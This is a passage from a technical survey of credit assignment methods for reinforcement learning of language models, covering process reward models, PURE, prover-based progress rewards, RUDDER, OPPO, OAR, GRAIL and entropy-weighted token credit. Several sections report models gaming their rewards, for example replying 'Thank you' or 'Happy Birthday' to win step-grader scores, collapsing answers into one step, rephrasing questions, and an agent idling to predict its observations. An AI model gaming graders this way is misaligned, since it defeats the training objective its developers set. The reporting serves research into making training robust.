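PRIME's scores are also differences, but they don't meet the first condition because they add up to $r_\phi(y)$. Without discounting, a token's credit from these scores is $r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$. The second term depends only on the prefix, so on average PRIME's step scores have the same effect as giving every token the learned outcome score $r_\phi(y)$. They may reduce noise, but they also add the learned model's errors about outcomes to the objective. Retraining that model on every batch should limit these errors.

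Cheng and colleagues score a response by its worst step, so padding can't raise the score and one mistake is enough to lower it. However, if every step risks a low score, this rule favours responses with fewer steps.

### How adding up scores caused training to collapse

PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method, approximates the minimum by giving low scores more weight:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\, r_i.$$

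Each step's credit is then the sum of its own weighted score and those of all later steps, minus a baseline. When $\tau$ is close to zero, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and the steps after it get nothing.

They illustrate the difference with a response that fails to rotate a complex number correctly. It has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, and the grader's scores can be negative. Leaving out the baseline, adding up the original scores gives the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps get negative credit. A model can therefore raise its total by planning without ever solving the problem.

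With $\tau = 1$, the weighted scores give every step negative credit, and the first incorrect step gets the most. But Cheng and colleagues trained with $\tau = 0.1$, where the same scores give about −0.66 to each of the first five steps, −0.58 to each of the next two and almost nothing to the last two. In this example, the minimum form gives nearly uniform credit up to the worst step, so much of its benefit may come from removing the reward for extra steps rather than from locating errors.

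In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding up the scores made training collapse at step 25, while using their minimum kept it stable for more than 200 steps.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores only, minimum form | 49.3 |
| Step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The runs with step scores reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that the answer-only run needed. Cheng and colleagues report final accuracies from each run's best checkpoint, and these are less conclusive. Most of the combined method's lead on this model comes from one small benchmark, where it scored 82.5% and the answer-only run scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead is only 0.6 points. But its average lead on those four is about 3.5 points with each of two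 other Qwen models, so the improvement probably isn't all chance.

The model eventually exploited the grader under the minimum form as well. Around training step 270, process rewards kept rising while answers got worse in the run trained on step scores alone, and the same thing happened in every such run. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the grader scores each step without access to later ones, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. The minimum form favors responses with few steps, which probably made this exploit easier.

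A different baseline, which divided by the number of steps, led the model to write its whole response as a single step, so the grader could no longer score steps separately.

Including correct answers for a tenth of the problems made training much more stable, but another run still collapsed within five updates when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. Long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check, and neither the check nor the step grader penalised the repetition.

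### Progress measured with another model

Setlur and colleagues propose paying for progress, the change in success rate across a step. They measure it for a different model, called the prover, which takes over the solution from that point. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mu$ the prover, a step $a$ after prefix $s$ gets the credit

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the value after the step for the model in training, $A^\mu$ is the prover's change in value, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress term.

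If the prover is the model in training, adding the second term only multiplies the expected update by $1 + \alpha$. Setlur and colleagues conclude that VinePPO, which uses the model's own advantages, should gain much less than a method with a well-chosen prover. Their conclusion rests on theory and a toy task. It is consistent with VinePPO's results because those gains come from less noise.

A different prover can help when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 2% of the time after a good step and never after a bad one. A prover that makes four attempts from the same point and keeps a correct one, if there is one, succeeds $1 - 0.98^4 = 7.8\%$ of the time after the good step. This makes the gap between the two steps nearly four times as large. The prover can also give positive credit to steps that make progress within a failed response, which may keep the model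 trying them.

A very strong prover does little to distinguish good steps from bad ones. If the model succeeds 90% of the time after one step and 60% after another, four attempts raise these rates to 99.99% and 97.4%, so the gap nearly disappears. A prover that can solve the problem from anywhere gives every step the same credit. In the theory, the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's advantages vary more across the model's possible steps, and smaller when the prover ranks those steps in the opposite order from the model.

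In the toy task, a model had to write a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in a ten-token text. Setlur and colleagues used nearly exact values, so grader errors could not affect the result. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. With a suitable prover, the model reached perfect accuracy in 350 iterations and learned about ten times as fast as with the outcome reward alone.

For real problems, they trained a grader to predict the prover's progress and used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy ended more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the models reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, even though both soon became stronger than it. The trained model also solved some problems that the original had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The speed-up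 is measured in iterations of reinforcement learning, and the grader must first be trained on data sampled from the prover.

This method changes the objective, because each step's credit includes only its own progress. If it also included the prover's later progress, the differences would telescope to $R - V^\mu(s)$, where $V^\mu(s)$ is the prover's value before the step, and any prover would leave the average update unchanged apart from its size. A second model therefore helps only by giving up the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which means a bad prover can harm training. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in it, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so every rephrasing earned a high score.

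### A prediction reward that drove success to zero

Even a small reward that telescopes can cause training to fail under GRPO. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on the household tasks in ALFWorld. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. A rule scored the prediction's accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1, and the agent received $0.1 \times (\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$. Because the intermediate scores cancel when these rewards are summed, their total over an episode was between −0.1 and 0.1, while completing the task earned 10.

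Every run that combined this reward with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model first scored zero at training step 30, the 8-billion one at step 65 and the 4-billion one at step 85. By the end, the agents had settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened, so they predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps allowed and never completed a task.

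Dividing by the group's standard deviation explains how such a small reward could dominate. If each run is one sample and all four runs in a group fail, two with a prediction bonus of +0.05 and two with −0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus ten times smaller would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. If one run had succeeded, the standard deviation would be about 4.3, and the bonus would contribute only about 0.01 to each advantage. Groups in which every run fails are common early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds.

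Wang's software amplified the bonus further. It pooled the steps of all four runs, up to 200 samples, and compared each step's reward with the others. The advantages in failed groups reached 5 to 9 in either direction, whether the coefficient was 0.1 or 0.01. Because each step was scored by its own reward, the bonus still affected training even though it cancelled over the run. The previous accuracy was already fixed, so training in effect rewarded accurate predictions. Wang also notes that the shaping theorem doesn't apply here, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.

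| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5 |
| Prediction reward | 1.0 |
| Prediction reward, groups with no success left out | 39.6 |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still gave no benefit. Removing the division after the collapse didn't restore performance. When Wang replaced the accuracy scores with random numbers of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. So amplified noise is harmful by itself, but complete collapse seems to require a score the agent can control.

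This is a preprint by an independent researcher who used a quarter of the usual training budget and a single random seed for many of the runs. The two- or three-point differences in the table are within the noise, but the fall to zero is much larger than the noise and recurred in eleven runs.

### Why outcome rewards remained the default

DeepSeek's R1 did not use a process reward model for reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1's developers suggested that checkable answers in mathematics and code provide enough signal, and that step graders introduce new failures because models learn to exploit them. Cheng and colleagues note that the R1 paper lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Sullivan likewise attributes the limited use of process reward models in reinforcement learning to exploitation and the cost of labels.

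Recent work mostly keeps the outcome reward and tries to use step scores in a limited role. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, aims to add step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of an answer checker. Step scores are harder to use well for agents, because a grader may reward activities that are useful only in moderation.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with a grader that rewarded behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent spent so many turns on the rewarded behaviour that 44.1% of its runs were cut off before it delivered a video, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone.

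Reducing the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, Fine Cut, it gained 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone. In one of Wang's runs, withdrawing the prediction reward early also prevented collapse, but the success rate ended at 40.1%, below the 49.5% reached without that reward. Temporary step rewards can therefore help an agent discover useful behaviour, but only if they reward something the task needs and stop before the agent learns to exploit them.

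## Dividing the final reward among tokens

A process reward model adds new scores to the outcome reward. A training method can instead use the outcome reward alone and estimate how much each token contributed to it. Some methods split the reward among the tokens, and others multiply uniform credit by a weight for each token.

### Paying for changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced return decomposition in 2019 with RUDDER, a method for games and other tasks where the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final reward from each prefix. If $g(s)$ is the prediction, step $t$ receives

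$$\tilde r_t = g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_t),$$

with $R$ in place of the prediction after the last step. With a perfect predictor, each payment would be the step's true advantage. Even with a poor one, the payments differ from $R$ in total only by a constant for each prompt, so, as with potential-based shaping, they don't change which responses are best.

For a language model with a single reward at the end, RUDDER performs the same subtraction as PPO at $\lambda = 0$ and has the same weakness. Suppose the prediction stays at 0.5 throughout the reasoning, as a flattened critic's would, and moves to 1 or 0 only when the answer appears. The answer then gets the whole ±0.5 and the reasoning gets nothing. If training credits each token only with its own redistributed reward, the model never learns which method to choose, which it would learn under uniform credit. Including all later redistributed rewards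 in each token's credit avoids this, but the predictor is then only a baseline.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan et al., 2024) divides the reward without training a separate predictor. In its setting, a neural network called the reward model gives the whole response a score $R$, combining information from all the tokens using attention weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. The method then gives token $t$ a reward of $\alpha_t R$. This takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't work when a short program checks the answer, because such a program has no attention weights.

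Chan and colleagues present their method as potential-based shaping. The per-token rewards still add up to $R$, so the best responses remain the best, but the average update can change. PPO credits a token with the rewards from its own position onwards and leaves out the earlier ones, which is safe only if the token can't affect them. Here it can, because the attention weights exist only once the response is complete. Suppose $R = 1$ and two interchangeable words differ only in how much of the final attention stays on the text before them, 80% for one and 40% for the other. The first word is credited with 0.2 and the second with 0.6, so training favours the second even though it's no better.

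Shapley values average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ steps and $v(S)$ the success rate when the response contains only the steps in $S$. Step $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Suppose a response states the lemma twice in the proof that succeeds 90% of the time with the lemma and 30% without it. Whichever statement comes first in the order contributes 0.6 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.3 when averaged over both orders. This split is a reasonable way to explain the response, but using it as credit in training would encourage repetition, because the useless second statement also gets 0.3.

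Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A response of 20 steps has about a million subsets, and each requires its own estimate of the success rate. Sampling a few orderings of the steps reduces the computation, but many subsets would still be texts with gaps that the model would never write.

### Estimating success by showing the answer

OPPO, the method of Li and colleagues, estimates the value after each token without a critic or extra continuations. It scores the response twice, once as usual and once with the correct answer $y^*$ added to the prompt. If a token becomes more likely when the model can see the answer, OPPO treats it as evidence that the response will succeed. The estimated value $\hat V$ starts near the group's success rate and changes with each token:

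$$\log\frac{\hat V_{t+1}}{1-\hat V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{\hat V_t}{1-\hat V_t} + \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, y^*)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The token's raw credit is $\hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t$, the change in the estimated chance of success. If seeing the answer doubles a token's probability, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.67, but an estimate of 0.98 rises only to 0.99.

The formula isn't exact, even if the model, when shown the answer, makes each choice with the same probabilities as in successful responses. In the three-step example, 90% of successful responses use method A, compared with 50% of all responses, so the ratio is 1.8. By Bayes' theorem, the value after A is $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$. OPPO multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead, which gives 0.64. For method B, it gives 0.17 instead of 0.1. The raw credits are therefore +0.14 for A and −0.33 for B, compared with true advantages of +0.4 and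 −0.4.

The error arises because the odds formula requires comparing successful responses with failed ones, while OPPO compares them with all responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is worst when the value is near one half.

In practice, OPPO uses only the size of the raw credit and takes the sign from the response's GRPO advantage. Before a final normalisation, every token in a correct response therefore gets positive credit and every token in a wrong one negative credit. The credits then no longer add up to $R$ minus the starting value. But without this rule, training collapsed after about 150 steps, because the model learned surface features that correlate with seeing the answer.

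| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4 |
| OPPO | 49.5 |
| OPPO, sign from the raw credit | 43.0 |
| OPPO, without tracking the value | 46.8 |
| OPPO, with a 32-billion-parameter model scoring the tokens | 51.3 |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The result in the last row reflects both better credit and knowledge from a larger model, so the gain of about 3 points in the second row is the fairer measure of the effect of better credit.

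### What a weight does to the average update

The outcome fixes the sign of OPPO's credit, so this credit is uniform credit multiplied by a positive weight. Most other attribution methods have the same form, replacing the credit $R - b$ of token $t$ with $w_t (R - b)$. The effect on the average update depends on what determines $w_t$.

Suppose first that the prefix alone determines the weight. With $g_t$ again the gradient of the token's log-probability, the argument for uniform credit gives

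$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s_t)\, g_t\, (R-b) \mid s_t\right] = w(s_t)\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_t A_t \mid s_t\right].$$

A weight at this prefix scales the average update and its noise by the same factor, without changing the average's direction, so a large weight doesn't make the better choice easier to detect. Weighting helps by shrinking the updates at prefixes where the choice doesn't matter. For example, a weight of zero on the idle opener would remove its random updates without removing anything useful. But the same model parameters produce the tokens at every position, so changing the relative size of the updates can still turn the total away from the gradient of expected reward.

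If the weight depends on the sampled token $a$, the token's average credit becomes

$$w(s_t,a)\,\big(A(s_t,a) + V(s_t) - b\big).$$

Under uniform credit, the term $V(s_t) - b$ is the same for every possible next token and has no effect. When tokens have different weights, the term is larger in magnitude for tokens with larger weights. Suppose the model has chosen method A, so the value is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.5. It then writes "so" or "therefore" with equal probability, and neither affects the outcome. If their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, their average credits are +0.6 and +0.2, and training makes "so" more likely. After method B, where the value is 0.1, the credits are −0.6 and −0.2, and training makes "so" less likely.

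A weight that depends on later text can bias training even when the baseline equals the value of the prefix. Suppose the model calls an unknown $x$ or $n$, and succeeds half the time with either name, so that the credit before weighting is +0.5 for a correct response and −0.5 for a wrong one. If $n$ always has a weight of 1, its average credit is zero. If $x$ has a weight of 1.5 in correct responses and 0.5 in wrong ones, its credits are +0.75 and −0.25, which average +0.25. Training then favours $x$ even though both names succeed equally often. Rescaling the weights to average 1 within each response also makes them depend on later text, even if the original weights depended only on the prefix.

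Positive weights also never change the sign of the credit. If a response chooses method A and then makes a mistake, the choice has a true advantage of +0.4 but receives credit of $-0.5\,w$, where $w$ is its weight. A weighting scheme that correctly identifies the choice as important and gives it a weight of 2 doubles the penalty. Method A still becomes more likely on average, but the weight doesn't correct the credit within the failed response.

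### Weights from position

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, weight tokens by position, without looking at their content. They adapt eligibility traces, a standard technique in which each new reward signal also updates earlier actions, with a strength that fades by a factor $\lambda$ per step. GRPO-λ has no critic to supply a separate signal for each token, so it uses the response's full advantage $A$ at every token. On the first update after sampling, a token followed by $m$ others therefore receives

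$$A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^m) = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{m+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the last token gets $A$ and tokens far from the end get almost $10A$. In a response of 1,000 tokens, all but about the last 30 get credit within 5% of $10A$, so the result is close to uniform credit of $10A$ per token. GRPO-λ is unrelated to Sullivan's λ-GRPO, which divides a token's term by the number of responses that share it.

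Parthasarathi and colleagues report an average gain over GRPO of more than 3 points on five mathematics benchmarks, and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried variants, including one that gives the *first* tokens the smallest weights, and all of them beat GRPO. The gains therefore seem unlikely to come from identifying the tokens that mattered. They may come from larger credit making the KL penalty relatively weaker. Running ordinary GRPO with a smaller penalty would test this.

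### Influence on the final answer

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* introduces OAR, which gives more weight to tokens that affect the model's final answer. Its more direct version, OAR-P, replaces one token of the reasoning with a meaningless padding token, keeps the rest fixed and measures how much the probabilities of the answer change:

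$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{answer}} \,\|\, P_{\text{answer}}^{(t\ \text{masked})}\right).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. OAR-P converts these scores into weights between 0 and 3, then rescales them to average 1 within the response.

Masking requires a separate pass for every token. OAR-G, a version that needs less compute, adds random noise to the numerical representations of all the reasoning tokens at once and uses a single gradient calculation to estimate how much each token contributed to the change in the answer.

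Both versions measure sensitivity, not the change in value. They also keep the later text, so if the model plans to use a substitution and then carries it out, masking the plan may barely change the answer, because the calculation is still there. In the paper's example, a word problem about a bag of cookies, OAR-P gives high scores mainly to numbers, operators and algebraic terms.

| Model | GRPO | Random weights | OAR-G | OAR-P |
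|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |

For the two larger models, the averages combine ordinary accuracy with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Random weights gave no improvement, so it matters which tokens get more credit. But this doesn't show that the improvement comes from favoring tokens that influence the answer. Giving more weight to all digits and operators might work as well, and would be a useful comparison. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

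Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, use the gradient of the answer directly. If $e_t$ is the numerical representation of token $t$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the negative log-probability of the answer tokens, the score is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. GRAIL takes the logarithm of the scores, standardises them within the response and clips the resulting weights. The answer itself gets the largest weight allowed. This would help in the earlier case where the model derived the right factor but chose the wrong letter, because more of the penalty would fall on the letter. Text after the answer has no influence on it, so its score is near zero. GRAIL gives this text a neutral weight, because otherwise the model might become less certain about when to stop.

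Pala and colleagues compared GRAIL with GRPO on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 4.3 points higher with GRAIL than with GRPO, or 3.6 on average. The more dramatic gains come from small samples. For example, OctoThinker-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled, but this was an increase from two correct answers to four in 90 attempts, three at each of 30 problems. They also report a p-value of about $10^{-8}$ over 30 comparisons, but the test treats the comparisons as independent, although the six for each starting model involve the same trained models. The gain on all five models is better evidence than the result on any single benchmark.

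### Distance between correct and wrong responses

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, compare the model's internal vectors in correct and wrong responses to the same prompt. Their method, SHEAR, divides each response into overlapping spans of up to 100 tokens. For each span, it finds the most similar span among the responses with the opposite outcome. The distance between the two, $d_k$, is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. A token's weight is the largest distance among the spans that contain it, divided by the average length $\bar n$ of the internal vectors:

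$$w_t = \frac{1}{\bar n}\max_{k:\, t \in \text{span } k} d_k.$$

To check what this distance measures, they sampled 16 continuations from many prefixes of responses to MATH-500 problems. Where the success rate changed by at least 1/16, the distance tended to rise as the rate fell, with a correlation of −0.42. This is a real connection to value, since estimates from 16 continuations are noisy and noise usually weakens a correlation.

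However, SHEAR turns the distance into credit in a questionable way. After a fatal mistake, the success rate is near zero and later steps can hardly lower it, so most of the penalty should go to the mistake itself. SHEAR instead gives large penalties to the whole stretch after it. The rule makes more sense in a correct response, because succeeding from a weak position is better than expected.

On mathematics, SHEAR gained 1.5 or 1.6 points over GRPO on each of three models, averaged over three training runs. On programming tasks, it gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. The scores come from the checkpoint in each run that did best on the test benchmarks themselves. A version with a different distance measure, which compared only the average direction of the vectors, scored 48.4, slightly below GRPO's 48.8. This suggests that such gains depend on details that are hard to predict from the idea alone.

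### Opposite weights for tokens that react to a hint

Two methods measure how much adding information to the prompt changes the model's predictions. One gives tokens more credit where the change is large and the other gives them less, yet both reportedly outperform GRPO.

SC-GRPO, which Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, introduce, shows the model another correct response $\tau$ from the same group. It measures the change in all the next-token probabilities and converts it into a weight:

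$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{D_t}{D_t + c}.$$

The constant $c$ is normally the 75th percentile of $D_t$ in the batch, so three quarters of the tokens keep at most half their credit. The reasoning is that if a solution doesn't change the prediction, the choice there probably has little to do with success. The weight depends on the whole distribution and on a different response, so it doesn't vary with the sampled token or the text after it. It therefore largely preserves the direction of the update at each prefix.

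CSCR, by He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, shows the model extravagant praise of its response in one pass and harsh criticism in another. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the resulting changes in the sampled token's log-probability, the weight depends on the larger change, $u_t = \max(|z_t^+|, |z_t^-|)$. A token with $u_t$ below 0.05 keeps a weight of 1. Above that,

$$w_t = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(u_t - 0.05)}\right),$$

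so a token loses at most 20% of its credit before CSCR rescales the weights to average 1. Unlike SC-GRPO's weight, this one depends on the sampled token, and through the rescaling on later text.

| | SC-GRPO | CSCR |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | Another correct response | Praise and criticism of the same response |
| Measurement | Change in the whole distribution | Change for the sampled token |
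| Credit where the change is large | Higher | Lower |
| Models | Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, long reasoning |
| GRPO's average score | 39.4 | 49.0 and 71.2 |
| The method's average score | 47.4 | 53.7 and 73.3 |

SC-GRPO's average covers mathematics, programming and two agent tasks, while CSCR's covers five mathematics benchmarks.

He and colleagues lower the credit because of patterns they found in 400 responses. When praise and criticism both changed a token's probability noticeably, they changed it in the same direction 91% to 96% of the time. Large changes were common for words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", and rare for digits and operators. They conclude that a large change mostly shows that a word is easy to replace, not that it mattered to the outcome. When they used the direction of the change to set the sign of the credit, training collapsed within about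 30 updates, even though this reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens.

This finding is also a problem for OPPO, because OPPO counts a rise in a token's probability after the model sees a right answer as evidence of success, even if seeing a wrong answer would raise it too. Subtracting the change under a wrong solution should remove the part common to both. RLCSD, another method in He and colleagues' comparison, contrasts correct and wrong responses in this way, but its average was only 0.3 to 0.5 points above GRPO's.

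The two methods may select different tokens. A correct solution can reveal the next step, while praise contains nothing about the problem. But He and colleagues also tried correct and incorrect reference solutions and reached the same conclusions, so the type of hint is probably not the whole explanation. The difference in reasoning length may also matter, since words like "Wait" are more common in long reasoning.

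Part of SC-GRPO's gain comes from changes other than token weighting. When every response in a group fails, SC-GRPO encourages exploration by rewarding responses that differ from a randomly chosen one. On LiveCodeBench, token weights raised the score from 39.6 to 41.4, and this bonus raised it to 43.2. SC-GRPO also leaves groups with exactly one correct response unweighted. In other groups, its weights average at most 0.625, so the hard prompts with only one correct response count at least 1.6 times as much relative to the others as they do under GRPO.

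CSCR's gain is large for such a small change. Only 15% to 18% of tokens reacted noticeably to either prompt, so at most about 3.5% of the credit moves to other tokens. The tokens that reacted probably make up a larger share of the gradient, because tokens the model gave a probability near 1 contribute little to it. CSCR also lengthened responses to about 11,500 tokens, compared with 9,500 to 10,000 for GRPO, and the extra length alone may have raised accuracy.

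He and colleagues' test of the opposite rule weakens both explanations the most. Raising the credit of the same tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less than lowering it did. Larger increases gave little improvement, and larger reductions made training collapse. If small changes in either direction help, the gain may come from how the weights affect the randomness of the model's output, or from variation between training runs, since He and colleagues report only one score per setting. A test of whether the choice of tokens matters would run both rules on the same model with several random seeds, and include a control that shuffles the same weights among the tokens.

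## Concentrating updates on uncertain tokens

The weights in the previous section mostly came from extra passes through the model or from comparisons between responses. The model's own uncertainty about the next token is cheaper to obtain, because training software already computes the probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are at a prefix:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

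where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, the entropy is 0.008 (with natural logarithms). An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and an even split between ten gives 2.3. Entropy depends only on the prefix, so it is the same whichever token the model then samples.

Researchers use the term "forking token" for a token sampled where entropy is high, because the reasoning could have gone several ways there. The methods below use entropy to choose where to concentrate updates, much as TreeRL uses a similar measure to pick branching points.

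### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is just under the entropy of an even split between two options. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest averages.

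They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO. In each batch, they kept the loss terms for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and set the rest to zero. The tokens they kept still get their response's uniform credit, so a good choice in a failed response is still penalised.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
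| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The accuracies are average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the lengths are average tokens per response. The largest gain was 11 points, for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, it was much less accurate than with ordinary training.

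A fifth of the tokens can be enough partly because the discarded 80% supply much less than 80% of the update. The average squared size of a token's gradient, measured at the model's output scores, is $1 - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2$, which is 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.002 in the near-certain example.

The mask depends only on the prefix, so it preserves the direction of the average update at each prefix it keeps. It removes updates at other prefixes, along with their noise. This could explain why accuracy doesn't fall, but a gain of several points also requires that the discarded updates were harmful.

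### Rules that also depend on the outcome

GTPO, which Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduce in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, keeps every token but changes its reward. Let $d_t$ be the number of correct responses that have a token at position $t$. In a correct response $i$, that token receives

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, d_t\, \frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}},$$

where the sum runs over the correct responses and the two constants add up to about 1. Wrong responses get a penalty of the same form with $1/H$ in place of $H$, so confident tokens receive the largest penalties. The idea is to encourage successful exploration and discourage confident mistakes.

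Suppose both constants are 0.5 and two correct responses have entropies of 0.9 and 0.1 at their 50th tokens. The rewards are then 1.4 and 0.6. Each token's reward therefore depends on the entropy at the same position in the other response, even though the two tokens may be unrelated. GTPO also subtracts the average reward across the batch. If 80% of the tokens belong to correct responses, that average is 0.8, and the token with a reward of 0.6 gets negative credit although its response was correct. Tan and colleagues report that GTPO outperforms DAPO.

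Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), from Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, has a similar aim but compares tokens within one response. It rescales entropy to a score $h_t$ between 0 and 1, using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the batch, and multiplies the response's credit $A$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\kappa\, \mathrm{sign}(A)\, h_t}}{\text{average of the same expression over the response}}, \qquad \kappa = \ln 4.$$

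The most uncertain tokens get four times as much credit as the most certain ones in a correct response, and a quarter as much penalty in a wrong one.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Margin-Credit Policy Optimization (MCPO), which keeps this formula but replaces entropy with the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, $M = p_1 - p_2$. The score is 1 for margins of 0.3 or less, 0 for margins of 0.9 or more, and linear in between.

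The two measures can rank distributions differently. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and 400 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 3.1, far above that of an even split between two tokens. But no other token is nearly as likely as the first, so the distribution scores 0.5 under MCPO, while the even split scores 1.

If a response has three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, their weights are 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 when the answer is right, and 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43 when it is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' short training runs, MCPO beat GRPO with every sample of training problems they tried, and its answers were two to three times longer.

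| Model | Samples of training problems | GRPO accuracy | MCPO accuracy | GRPO length | MCPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | 5 | 29.40 | 35.95 | 1,208 | 3,275 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3 | 23.04 | 27.79 | 1,621 | 3,697 |

The gain on MiniCPM is 6.55 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 9.0. The gain on Qwen is 4.75 points, based on three pairs of runs, with a t-test p-value of 0.083. Liu and colleagues treat the Qwen result as consistent in direction but not established.

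### What the outcome-dependent rules do on average

These rules look as if they concentrate learning on uncertain tokens, but on average they often don't. Let $w^+$ and $w^-$ be a token's weights in correct and wrong responses, and suppose that they depend only on the prefix. This is nearly true of EAPO and MCPO, apart from the division by the response's average. With baseline $b$, the credit is $(1-b)\,w^+$ after a correct answer and $-b\,w^-$ after a wrong one. Since the reward $R$ is either 1 or 0, we can write both cases as

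$$\big[(1-b)\,w^+ + b\,w^-\big]\,R - b\,w^-.$$

The last term is the same for every possible next token, so it doesn't affect the average update. The bracket scales the average update at that prefix without changing its direction.

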